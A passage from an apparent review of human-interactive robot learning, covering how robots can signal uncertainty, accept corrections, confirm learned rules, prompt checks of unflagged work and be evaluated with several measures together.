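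These percentages are not probabilities of a bad cut, because nobody matched them to a record of good and bad cuts. The researchers tested the measure on cuts they had designed to hit bone, so they did not learn how often it would give false alarms in ordinary work. The light also turns red when a hand comes too close or the knife hits something hard. A separate colour for doubt would let a worker across the room tell from the colour alone whether to step back or inspect the meat.

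Earlier experiments suggest signals for other situations:

| What the person is doing | Signal to try | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Free to talk | A spoken question about one item | Simon learned far more when it asked questions |
| Guiding the arm by hand | Air pressure within reach of one hand | Teachers improved about as much as with a screen, and finished faster |
| Busy with another task | An alert or light, with details on a screen | Jiang and colleagues' participants valued alerts most when they were busy |
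| Already watching the robot | A pause over the doubtful item | Onlookers read doubt from speed, but most of the PR2's teachers missed it |

The entry for pauses is the least certain. A designer who uses motion should explain it in advance or add a few words.

### Correction at the point of doubt

A signal is more useful if the person can respond to it immediately. Before each cut, for example, the meat-cutting robot's screen shows the planned path over a photograph of the meat and waits for approval. The worker can drag, add or remove points on the path, and the robot follows the edited path. A kitchen robot could show a photograph of the open cupboard with the bowl in its planned place and let its owner drag the bowl to another shelf.

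Twenty experts, half from robotics and half from the meat industry, watched demonstrations of the robot. They rated the version with the screen and the uncertainty light higher for safety, usefulness and reduced need for monitoring than a version that cut without showing its plan. But when they ranked the two versions directly, the average ranks were similar. They agreed much more on safety, with 17 of the 20 preferring an automatic stop to a manual button. Parekh and colleagues did not measure how often people corrected the plan or whether the cuts improved. Each edit changed only the current cut, so a robot that learns from people would also need to store the edits and work out what they had in common.

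People should also be able to answer in their own words. In the simulated arm study, accuracy in interpreting replies fell from 79 to 54 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL and from 77 to 48 per cent for Cosmos3-Nano when the person described what had happened instead of naming one of the listed causes. One reply, "only half of it is visible", was misinterpreted as meaning that the robot had the wrong name for the object. Two other models were about as accurate with descriptions as with named causes. Designers should therefore test a robot with ordinary replies. They can reduce the risk of misunderstanding by offering named options ("Hook, cupboard or somewhere else?") and having the robot repeat its interpretation before it acts.

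### Showing what the robot learned

After a correction, the robot should say what rule it has inferred, such as "I'll hang all the mugs on hooks." An owner who meant only the blue mug can then limit the rule before the robot moves the rest. Habibian and colleagues' study of a robot arm that asks questions offers some support for this, because people who could see what the arm had learned also knew when to stop teaching it.

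The next time the lesson matters, the robot can confirm it again by saying, "Blue mug on the hook, as you showed me." Mirenzi and Admoni's model of teacher drift implies that when several people teach the robot, those who missed the lesson need this reminder most. The reminder probably won't raise trust, since even the people who saw the face detector improve did not trust it significantly more.

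A robot should confirm only what it has learned. If it can't learn to tell glass from clear plastic, it should say so and offer an alternative, such as leaving clear bowls on the counter.

### Checking the parts nobody asked about

Signaling doubt about one part of a system's output can make people pay less attention to the rest. Several people who used U-Lens said they read the unmarked text less carefully, and one said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Zheng and colleagues found a related problem with questions, which made people less likely to notice faults in the parts the AI had asked about.

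Mei and colleagues suggest letting people switch between the marked items and the full text, and telling them what the system has not checked, but they did not test either idea. For a robot, there is better evidence for short descriptions of every action, which helped people in the puzzle task reject an AI's wrong moves even when the AI expressed no doubt.

A kitchen robot could also ask its owner to check one randomly chosen dish from each load, whether or not the robot is sure about it. The owner would then still look at some dishes the robot hadn't flagged, and the checks would measure the error rate used in the rule for when to ask. The estimate would improve slowly, since after 20 checks without a mistake, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 14 per cent.

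The robot shouldn't count the lack of a correction as approval until someone has checked the dish. Some of the people Hilpert and colleagues surveyed would withhold corrections on purpose, to let the robot become independent or to test what it had learned.

### Recommendations for the field

In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025) make four recommendations on the wider problem of robots that learn while interacting with people. The recommendations come from discussions at three research workshops, so they are informed opinion rather than experimental results.

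- **Treat people as people, not oracles.** Robots should expect teachers to be busy, inconsistent and sometimes wrong.
- **Do more with less.** A robot in a home should learn from little data, with limited computing power and little human effort.
- **Move beyond fixed roles.** People learn while they teach, and a robot can help them become better teachers.
- **Take the risks seriously.** Some users will teach harmful behaviour. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned to produce hateful messages from Twitter users within 16 hours in 2016.

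The recommendation about oracles applies directly to the rule for asking, which assumes a teacher who never tires and has the right answer. Baraka and colleagues also imagine a household robot that chooses whom to ask, consulting the grandfather about cooking and the mother about the car. This raises the chance of a correct answer and spreads the interruptions among the family. They suggest that a robot should also warn well-meaning teachers when a lesson could lead to unsafe behaviour. If an owner tells the robot to keep glass on a low shelf, the robot could point out, before storing the rule, that the toddler might reach it there.

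### What to measure

Baraka and colleagues complain that researchers lack standard measures for such robots, and that some test them with simulated teachers while others use experts or novices. For a robot that discloses its uncertainty, an evaluation should report at least five results together. Suppose a kitchen robot puts away 100 dishes, 10 of them wrongly, and its owner moves six of the wrong ones and three of the right ones:

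| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Needed corrections that people made | 6 of 10 wrong placements | 60% |
| Needless corrections | 3 of 90 right placements | 3.3% |
| Learning gained | Accuracy on similar dishes before and after teaching | For example, from 90% to 95% |
| Workload | Time spent on teaching and checking, plus a questionnaire | For example, 12 minutes a week |
| Trust against reliability | Dishes the owner expects to be right, minus those that are | For example, 98 − 90 = 8 too many |

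Any one of these results can mislead on its own. Corrections may fall because the robot has improved or because its owner has stopped opening the cupboard, and only a count of uncorrected mistakes can distinguish the two. Higher trust is good if the owner used to underestimate the robot, but dangerous if the owner already expected too much of it. Learning needs a separate test in which the robot works unaided, because a robot that asks about every dish can place them all correctly without learning anything.

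The tests of systems built so far each leave gaps. Jiang and colleagues measured performance, workload and trust, but their robot did not learn from the participants. The test of U-Lens counted needless checks but not the errors people overlooked in unmarked text, and the meat-cutting study relied mainly on experts' opinions. A fuller evaluation would randomly assign households to a robot that signals its uncertainty or to the same robot without those signals. It would run for several weeks, because ten minutes is too short for people to tire of the questions or stop checking the cupboard.
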